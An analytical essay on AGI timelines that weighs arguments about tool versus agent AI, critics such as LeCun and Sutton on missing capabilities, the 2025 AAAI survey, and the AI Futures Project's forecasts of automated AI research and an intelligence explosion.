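Gwern replied that tools would lose to agents, for two reasons. The more familiar one is economic. People would rather have a machine take them to their destination than give them excellent directions. A human who has to approve every action also limits how much a faster machine can help, so removing the human brings a larger gain as the machine improves. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the computer and one for the person checking it. If the computer becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds, so the firm is not quite twice as fast. Removing the person as well would make it about two hundred times as fast as it was originally.

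Human error adds to the pressure from speed. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people added value by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings in advance.

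Saving time is a persuasive reason to automate work in which people check many small decisions, but a less persuasive reason to automate decisions that people make rarely. If a company's directors take a week to choose a project and machines then work on it for a year, replacing the directors would save about 2% of the time. Drexler argued that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions over to AI, and that people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops. A delivery company wants vans that drive themselves, but it has no use for vans that choose where the parcels go. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build AI that works autonomously within a job, and a much less clear incentive to give it open-ended goals.

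Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what to look up. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its results often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by choosing not to act. So, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, the best agent should at least match the best tool.

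The difficulty with this argument is that Gwern defines actions too broadly. They include adjusting the learning rate during training, and "attention", which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of a network's input. Every current language model uses attention, and so does a translation program. Giving some words in a sentence more weight than others is very different from pursuing goals in the world. Gwern shows that giving a system choices makes it better at learning, but it doesn't follow that the best systems will be general agents in Constantin's sense.

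Some defenders of tool AI reply that most of a system's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of data, and that developers need to add only a thin layer to turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. If the layer is thin, someone can add it quickly once the predictor is good enough, which weakens the case for a long wait. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that progress on language models that only help with planning isn't a direct threat but would speed things up when agents arrive, and that researchers will make agents anyway because they love making things.

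### Whether ordinary research could supply the missing capacities

Constantin's readers replied to her point about robots that a program can learn what its actions cause by playing video games. It sees the result of each move at once and can try again millions of times for little more than the cost of the computing. Companies had already trained AI on multiplayer games when she wrote, so the data existed, and more would become affordable as investment grew.

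Games are simpler than the world, and a program that has learned a game's physics may not be able to function in a real kitchen. Constantin notes that training robots in simulations has not been very effective. This gap between simulation and reality matters much less for software, because a coding agent that changes a program and runs it is experimenting on the program itself. Much of AI research consists of writing and running programs, so a system could learn the causal knowledge needed for that work without a body.

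Readers also questioned her standard, since people often get causation wrong. One reader mentioned a baseball player who wore odd socks in every game because he had once done so and played well. An agent may need only the causal reasoning that people use in everyday life, which allows for such mistakes.

They disagreed more about the chess engine. One pointed out that engineers can easily connect an engine to a vision network so that it plays from photographs. Another replied that a person wrote the code that translates between the two systems, and neither system understands the game in both forms. That is true, but brains also have specialised parts, and people don't usually say that a person lacks a world model because the visual cortex can't play chess. The whole system's abilities matter more for predicting danger than whether any single part has them.

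A later essay on the blog Deep Dish, written in 2025, agrees with Constantin that current methods don't lead to agency and quotes her with approval. But it concedes that language models had to work out causality and build world models to keep improving at predicting text, and these are two of the three capacities she said were missing. The argument now depends on a different claim, that an agent must have something at stake. An amoeba has to keep its internal chemistry within certain limits or it dies, and on this view all its behaviour follows from that. A language model has no blood pressure or temperature to defend, and its mistakes don't threaten its existence, so the essay concludes that it can imitate wanting something but can never want it.

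This may be a good account of what it is to be alive, but it is a weaker reason to expect safety. A chess program has no fear of losing, yet it defends its king very well because its designers built it to win. A machine could likewise pursue a harmful goal effectively without anything like hunger. Deep Dish accepts that developers may get "quasi-agents" good enough for many uses, though this would take a huge amount of computing. If quasi-agents could do AI research, the difference between them and real agents would matter little to the timing of an intelligence explosion.

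Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training that makes AIs more effective also tends to make them more driven. If so, researchers could produce agents while trying only to build better assistants, and their aims are weak evidence of what they will produce. Researchers can test this claim against the behaviour of recent systems.

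One reader doubted that anybody would notice when a system acquired the missing capacities. A network with a world model might look much like one without, since both consist of billions of numbers that nobody can easily read. A system might also be capable of agency but show it only when a user's task calls for it. The reader compared this to walking towards a cliff in the dark, where not knowing the distance is a poor reason to stride ahead. This argument doesn't show that dangerous systems are near, but it does mean that anyone who says a capacity is absent needs to have tested for it, and failing to find it in ordinary use is a weak test.

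### What Constantin changed her mind about

The premise about incentives held up worst, as Constantin herself explained. She had expected that nobody would invest heavily in AI-trained robots, because chatbots were profitable and robotics was hard. But the mavericks were able to get funding and respect. The robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and another company, Skild, reportedly raised close to $300 million for a general robotics model. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company devoted to AGI.

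Constantin traced the mistake to how she had thought about institutions. She had seen many lazy, cliquish people and many useful technologies that made no progress, so she expected the same from AI. But an industry can advance even if most of its members aren't adventurous. When whoever builds the most powerful technology stands to make a huge amount of money, those who try what works will tend to displace those who don't. If 99 investors in 100 reject an unusual approach, the hundredth can still pay for the experiment. Constantin now believes that anyone with "a halfway credible pitch" for a better approach will get an adequate chance to test it. She has also met competent, insightful people who want to build true AGI, so she no longer expects insightful people to avoid it.

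*If Anyone Builds It* says companies work on agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The incentives Constantin described therefore seem to count against the argument she first used them to make. The field rewards incremental progress on whatever sells, and systems that finish a job by themselves sell well.

She also gave up her broader scepticism about machine learning. She now thinks the industry will probably create minds as fully intelligent as people sooner or later, though she gives no date. She kept two doubts, about agency and about the physical world. She still thought agency was special in some way she didn't fully understand, and she didn't believe any model had it at the time. She also expects no drug to reach clinical trials without first being tested in cells or tissue in a laboratory, however good the software gets, because papers and manuals don't contain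 enough information to make inventions work on the first try.

The doubt about physical experiments seems right, since the need to run them would slow down much of what people imagine a superintelligence doing. But it applies less to the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because experiments in AI research are mostly training runs and tests on computers, which are expensive but don't require waiting for cells to grow.

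### Few researchers and a long wait

Even if hardly anyone were working on the missing capacities, the wait for AGI would not necessarily be long, because nobody knows how much work remains. Suppose, for illustration, that the work would take one researcher 2,000 years and could be divided neatly. Ten people would need 200 years, but 1% of a field of 100,000 researchers would need only two. A critic could truthfully say that 99% of AI research was aimed elsewhere and still be badly wrong about when AGI would arrive. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted about 70 projects openly aimed at AGI in 2020, before most of the recent money arrived.

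Research doesn't really divide into work on general agents and work on other things, which makes the number of people in each group an even poorer guide to when AGI will arrive. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in a 2017 paper. Tens of thousands of people now work with it. Large teams have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no commercial plant exists.

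The number of people working on the missing capacities also changes. One of Constantin's readers expected investment in AI to grow by orders of magnitude, and the smartest people to become excited about AGI and work on whatever was still missing. Researchers seem likely to do this if current methods stall, because whoever solved the problem holding everyone up would become famous. If the methods keep improving, researchers have less reason to look elsewhere, but there is also more reason to doubt the claim that those methods can't supply the missing capacities.

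In another exchange, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks AGI will need a different approach from today's, argued more generally that someone is probably already working on whatever AGI turns out to need, because the field is broad and not everyone in it works on language models or even deep learning. His opponent had objected that a new approach would need years of refinement before it worked well. Byrnes answered that fifteen years would be more than enough. The field had taken thirteen years to get from the time before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to the systems he was writing about, and seven years to get there from the time before large language models. He wanted people to treat 2040 or even 2055 as real dates to plan for.

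Byrnes's history shows that a new approach can take over quickly once it starts to work. It is weaker evidence of how long an approach takes to start working, since researchers had studied neural networks for decades before AlexNet. In 1990, "Somebody is probably working on it" could have been true of neural networks, but a forecaster who expected rapid success would have been wrong. So Byrnes gives a good reason not to infer a long wait from the small number of researchers, but he doesn't give a reason to expect a short one.

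Someone who still accepts Constantin's original argument should therefore be quite unsure about the date. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds the missing ideas and builds a general agent. The cumulative chance doesn't reach one half until the fourteenth year, which fits an expected wait of more than ten years, but there is a 23% chance that it happens within the first five.

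## The view that AGI needs ideas beyond today's main methods

Constantin expected that hardly anyone would look for the ideas a general agent needs. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who both helped invent modern machine learning, accept that the leading laboratories are trying hard to build AGI. But they think the main methods, training on human data and then reinforcement learning, will not produce it.

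LeCun left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's main methods. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Both men now need investors to believe that the main methods will fall short, just as the heads of the large laboratories need investors to believe the opposite.

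### Predicting the physical world

LeCun thinks an intelligent system must be able to predict the effects of its actions. In remarks that Brown University (2026) published in April, he said a system could use a world model, which makes such predictions, to plan. A robot clearing a table, for example, could predict that pulling the cloth would bring the plates down, and so lift them off first. People rarely write such things down because everyone knows them, so a system that learns mainly from text has little chance to learn them.

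He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second. That comes to about 100 trillion bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next, and because children born blind grow up intelligent on far less data. But it shows that text is only a small part of the data a learner could use.

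Video is hard to learn from, though. A text predictor can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, is also unpredictable. LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns each scene into a compressed description and predicts the next description instead of the next image. If a car approaches a red light, the system should predict that the car will stop, and can ignore the reflections on its bonnet.

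Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun in May 2025 as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would never produce human-level AI. Talking later to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that current models are useful and have a market, but said they would absolutely not lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his claim that language models are essentially useless on signals such as video from industrial sensors. He thinks this is why there are still no household robots, and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions.

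A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and still be unable to load a dishwasher, because the definition leaves out physical work. AI research also happens mostly on computers, so even if LeCun is right about robots, that gives little reason to doubt an early intelligence explosion. His argument counts against one only if AI systems predict the physical world poorly because they are weak at prediction in general.

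### Learning after training

When a laboratory releases a language model, it stops changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Users can still give the model documents, instructions and notes from earlier conversations, but it otherwise starts each conversation afresh. Such written material is enough for many jobs, but it helps much less with skills that are hard to write down, such as a researcher's sense of which surprising results are worth following up.

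In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview with Sutton and Javed, Sutton says it is odd to expect PhD-level expertise from something that has stopped learning. He thinks all learning is continual, and that the field needed a special term for it only because it had begun to build systems that stop learning.

His general reason for thinking this matters is what he and Javed call the **big world hypothesis**. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. A system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and because no amount of prior training can cover everything, the system has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

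Engineers can't just leave training switched on, because of a problem called **catastrophic forgetting**. Each weight contributes to many skills, so adjusting the weights to fit one new example can damage much of what the network already knew. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on all of it together. Javed accepts that this is a form of continual learning, but it doesn't let one person teach their own copy of the model something specific.

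Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and his cure has two parts:

- **Separate step sizes.** A step size sets how far training moves a weight. The system would learn a different one for each weight, so that most weights barely move and old knowledge survives, while a few change quickly.
- **Fresh units.** Networks start with random weights, and training gradually uses up that variety. Sutton's group published an algorithm in *Nature* called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training then finds out which of them are useful.

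Sutton hopes to have a far better form of continual learning within a couple of years. Javed doubts that developers could add it to an existing model, because a network has to learn *how* to learn from the beginning. If he is right, they would have to train a new model from scratch, which is expensive but which laboratories already do. If Sutton is right about the solution, the lack of good continual learning might delay AGI by only a few years.

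Sutton and Javed object just as strongly to relying on people for training material. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in support of language models. Sutton thinks these models illustrate both sides of the lesson, because they use enormous computing power but depend on a finite stock of human writing.

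Laboratories are trying to get past that limit with synthetic data, or computer-generated training material. Sutton calls this a big mistake. Javed objects that engineers are still needed to produce the data. To build a drone that flies by echolocation, for example, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. The interviewer replies that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answers that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations and fix them whenever they didn't match real driving.

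This is a fair account of how laboratories work, but the holiday test assumes that only people can do the engineers' job. If AI systems learned to choose the data and build the simulations, the process could continue without the engineers. The argument therefore can't rule out automated AI research, because one of its premises is that such research hasn't happened.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that learning by imitation and learning from experience are closer than Sutton allows. He compares predicting the next word to a game that lasts one move, with a reward for the right word, and says reinforcement learning makes the game longer. He also suggests that human data may be like fossil fuel, which will run out but got civilisation to the point where it could develop alternatives. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's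 ideas. If so, the best AI systems could still work as Sutton expects, but AGI would not have to wait for them.

### Learning from few examples

Neural networks usually need far more practice than people, who can often learn a card game from one explanation and a couple of hands. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game *StarCraft II*, was trained on 971,000 games between people before it started to play against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of nonstop play. This matters because many jobs supply few examples. A company may go through only one merger, and an AI laboratory can afford only a few of its largest training runs.

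The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* treats the ability to learn quickly and efficiently as the whole issue. It defines general intelligence as that ability, which a huge set of slowly learned skills does not amount to. The author puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. That confidence is hard to justify. If the chance were the same every year, 1 in 1,000 over seven years would mean a median wait of nearly 5,000 years. The author could reply that the chance will rise as research advances, but would then have to explain how anyone can know it is still so low.

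Another question is what to count as learning. A language model needs an enormous amount of text in training, but it can then often learn a new task from two or three examples in a user's message. Training might be more like evolution, which also took a very long time, and learning from those examples more like a person's education. Critics answer that a model can learn from so few examples only when the new task resembles something in its training data.

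Marcus (2025) argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that about half a trillion dollars has gone into the premise that scaling would produce AGI, and that this premise has failed. His underlying objection is that neural networks generalise unreliably, which he has illustrated since the 1990s with a simple example. A small network is trained to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. It copies new numbers ending in 0 perfectly, but when given one that ends in 1, it still puts a 0 at the end, because that was always right in training. A person would have learned the rule "copy what you see", which works for any digit.

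Modern networks are far larger and train on far more varied data, so few ordinary tasks now fall outside their training data. Marcus worries about the tasks that still do. Sutton shares this worry, and in a September 2025 interview he and Patel discussed how poorly current designs generalise to unfamiliar cases.

Even rare failures matter in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes can do much better, so the calculation applies mainly to mistakes it doesn't detect. Those are likely to be most common in the unfamiliar situations Marcus has in mind.

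### Planning at several levels and finding new concepts

Sutton thinks the field has barely started on planning at several levels of detail. A person planning a trip to another city decides to take a flight, then to get to the airport, then to find their keys, without planning each muscle movement. Each level of the plan needs concepts that leave out the details below it, and some idea of what will happen at that level. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could plan because its designers gave it the rules of the game, and mathematical systems can plan because software checks whether each step of a proof is valid. In most other situations, the planner has to learn the rules.

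Sutton also says that no system has learned a model and then planned with it, though he expects someone to find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, is a good one. It learned how board games and Atari games behave without being given the rules, and used what it had learned to plan. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself. That claim is more defensible, because MuZero only looked ahead one move at a time.

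Language models can partly avoid the problem because human language already contains concepts at every level. A coding agent can write a plan, split it into parts and work through them. This should work well where people have already found the right concepts. The last missing ability, finding new concepts, is therefore the most important one for research.

In the 18th century, many scientists thought heat was a fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones. Better measurements could improve that theory, but to replace it, someone had to think of heat as motion. Javed says people make such shifts by building new abstractions from their experience and planning with them, a skill he says is "totally missing" from current systems. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton says generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries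 because it can't evaluate what it produces.

The second claim is too broad. Models can already check programs and proofs with the help of software, and Sutton treats mathematics as a field where the rules are known. His case is stronger where nothing can check the answer quickly, as with the choice of a research direction. AI systems that could do only easily checked work might greatly speed up AI research and then run out of improvements to make.

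### Impossible or unsolved

None of these critics has proved that the main methods can't supply the missing abilities, and some make much stronger claims than others. LeCun says that language models, however large, will never reach human level, and he thinks physical prediction and the planning that depends on it are beyond them. Marcus is nearly as pessimistic about whether scaling can produce reliable generalisation. Sutton and Javed think continual learning is impossible for today's finished models but achievable with new algorithms. They also say that current systems can't form new concepts, and they are trying to build systems that can.

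Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, thinks the gaps are difficult but surmountable. In October 2025, he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. The problems he named included continual learning and weaknesses in using computers and in handling images and sound. His experience at Tesla made him cautious. Getting a car to drive correctly 90% of the time is enough for a good demonstration, but reaching 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%.

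Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, names many of the same gaps but expects AGI sooner. He has said that current systems still need continual learning, better world models and the ability to plan over long periods. *Expert Survey* (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI is "probably three to five years away". It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought that convincing obstacles were rapidly running out.

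Hassabis and Karpathy largely agree about what is missing, but their predicted dates for AGI are several years apart. Getting from a list of gaps to a date requires estimating how long each gap will take to close, and nobody has a good method for that. The blogger chrhenning reports in *Continual Learning* that, under a 2025 definition of AGI based on human cognitive skills, AI had made effectively no progress on storing long-term memories. Chrhenning concludes that this makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive, which seems closer to the truth than a confident forecast of either five or fifty years.

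### What the AAAI survey asked

The most often cited evidence for this view is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The association asked its members how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". It published the results in March 2025, alongside a report by 24 senior researchers (AAAI, 2025).

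Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that academics see more fundamental obstacles than company researchers do, so a sample with more company staff might have been less sceptical. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

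RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough. Most wanted to add symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as tax software does. About 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, but that is only about 160 people. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents combining neural networks with symbolic AI as a possible route to human-level AI. Some language models already combine the two to some extent, because they use a symbolic system when they write and run a program. It is unclear whether this would count towards the symbolic half that respondents had in mind.

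A bigger problem is that the main question doesn't distinguish people who think AGI needs a revolution from people who think it needs a few improvements. Both groups should answer that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to be enough, so someone who gives that answer could still expect AGI in 2030.

Some researchers once held that scaling alone would be enough to reach AGI. *Position* (2026) quotes a 2022 DeepMind paper which said that scaling data, computing power and parameters could produce an agent able to do a large number of tasks and quickly learn more. *Position* itself argues that scaling helps but brings diminishing returns, and that developers should build systems of agents instead of relying on a single model.

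Laboratories have moved in that direction by adding reinforcement learning, letting models work for longer before answering, and connecting them to tools, stored notes and other models. They still use more computing power every year, but the phrase "scaling up" doesn't make clear how they use it. Some of these methods were already in use when AAAI ran its survey. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the 24 researchers knew about the new reasoning models and still saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. But the answers are now at least 19 months old and don't show what the same people would say about today's systems.

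### A limit that researchers overcame

Defenders of the main methods point out that critics have declared neural networks a dead end before. According to MIT Technology Review, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert helped turn the field against neural networks. The book analysed the perceptron, an early network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold.

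A single-layer perceptron can't learn "one or the other, but not both". Its two inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and it switches on when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then also greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

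Adding another layer solved the problem. One unit in the middle detects that at least one input is on, a second detects that both are, and the output switches on only if the first unit is active and the second isn't. Researchers already knew such networks could exist, but they had no good way to train them. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that an algorithm called backpropagation could train them, and laboratories still use it.

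Critics can cite the same history. No amount of scaling would have got a single-layer perceptron past the limit. Overcoming it took an idea that needed 17 years to catch on, and another 26 years passed before AlexNet made neural networks dominant. If continual learning needs a similar idea, AGI could be decades away, even if the idea looks simple in hindsight.

The remedies today's critics propose are also fairly close to current practice. JEPA is a neural network that learns by prediction, and Sutton describes continual backprop as ordinary backpropagation with new random units added. If either succeeds, laboratories with huge computing budgets could try it within months. They might still be slow to develop such an idea themselves. Javed thinks they are stuck, because a new approach performs worse at first and a company with a product to sell can't accept that. But AMI Labs has raised over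 $1 billion, so investors are willing to fund at least some of the work he says the large laboratories can't do.

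## The view that an intelligence explosion is close

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion within a few years agree with LeCun and Sutton that today's AI systems lack important abilities. But they expect AI systems to take over AI research first, and then to develop the missing abilities much faster than human researchers could.

### How automated research would lead to an explosion

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, has a model of this process with three stages. An outline on the podcast feed LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists them as automating coding, automating "research taste", and the explosion itself. With the experiments and the effects on other work added, the argument is:

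1. AI systems take over the coding that AI research requires.
2. They also take over the experiments, from setting up a test to interpreting the result.
3. They become as good as the best people at research taste, the ability to choose what is worth trying.
4. A company runs huge numbers of fast copies, which build better AI systems, which then do the research better still.
5. The systems that come out of this process can do most other work too.

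The first two steps are under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reports that research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. In one early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

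Many people who hold this view consider **research taste**, the ability to pick promising ideas, to be AI's weakest research skill. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred plausible ideas for improving its training method but only enough computing power to test ten properly. A researcher with good taste picks ten that are likely to work, and so makes much more progress with the same computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays the view that people are still necessary because their ideas and taste are better, and that if this changes, "the rest follows". Chan and colleagues say that AI systems can already predict which research ideas will succeed more accurately than human experts, but only in some situations.

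The fourth step depends on how many copies a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The copies would also work all 168 hours of the week, while most people work about 40. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person, it would do about 42 weeks of human work every week.

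Research would speed up less than these numbers suggest. They are based on the assumption that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and they include the researchers but not the computers needed for experiments. If twenty million researchers shared the computers that a few thousand use now, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

Still, software has an advantage over other technologies that help improve themselves. Better chips help engineers design better chips, but building a factory takes years, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues illustrate how fast this could go, starting from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If, after full automation, each doubling took about 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings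 would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today. The 76% figure comes from sparse historical data, and critics of the feedback-loop argument expect diminishing returns to make each doubling slower than the last.

The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, Sutton's co-author. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, but give no probability for an explosion. They call the evidence "mixed and in some cases indirect" and say the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would require.

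They are especially unsure about computing power. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion, but if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large ones, computing power matters much less. The paper also points out that training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

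The last step, from AI research to other work, may also be slow, because experiments in fields like biology give slower and noisier feedback than tests on a computer. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general. People who expect this step to be quick think that automated researchers would soon build systems that learn better from slow feedback.

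### Why nobody has to set out to build a general agent

AI companies are already trying to automate AI research, and they have good reasons to start with it. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies also know their own work better than anyone else's, and the first to automate AI research would have a large advantage over its competitors.

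As in Drexler's account, an explosion would therefore not have to wait for Constantin's maverick dreamers. Automated research could produce the general agent later.

But this doesn't answer her doubts about what current methods can produce. Research taste may depend on the abilities that critics say are missing. Javed, for example, thinks current systems can't form new concepts from experience, and a researcher who can't do that might only choose among variations on existing ideas. If he is right, progress could stall at the third step, however many people work on it.

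### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its members had moved their dates sharply forward. The announcement, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, uses two milestones:

- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** can take over AI research entirely. A company with one would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
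- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

Every forecaster on the team now thinks an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Eli Lifland, one of the group's main forecasters, moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027 in the update. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates on the team, gave an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 as recently as August.

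These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The team wants companies to slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and 2027 passed without an SAR, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right.

The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so if a laboratory's staff worked 1.7 times as fast with the same computers, its progress would speed up by less.

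The team used several methods to estimate a date from this. Most extend a recent trend until it reaches the level an SAR would need. One uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

| Method in Lifland and colleagues' update | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
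| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains from AI keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point on the index speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough for an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
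| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method uses the AI Futures Model to simulate many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. The team kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, then checked when those reached an SAR. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining simulations accelerated less steeply.

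The February date deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The filter therefore keeps a small and extreme set of runs, and they are the wrong ones if METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even if the estimate is right, a model that assigned such a low probability to the present may be a poor guide to next year. The team looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

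The simpler methods don't have this weakness, and several are conservative in that they ignore any further acceleration from automation. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be, because several start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic published about itself. One error could therefore move many of the dates together.

### How the group's earlier forecasts changed

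The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. In April 2025 it published its best-known work, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had held a median of 2027 for AGI since 2022, but the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. The scenario was therefore already slightly faster than he expected when it came out.

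The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's later estimate covers this same period, so the team seems to have revised its view in the wrong direction on the question that now matters most to its forecast.

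The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August, the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and adopted a new way to calculate them. It had previously relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will steepen.

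They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today and full automation corresponds to twenty times as fast, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about two years if each takes six months. The answer is still sensitive to the uplift chosen to represent full automation.

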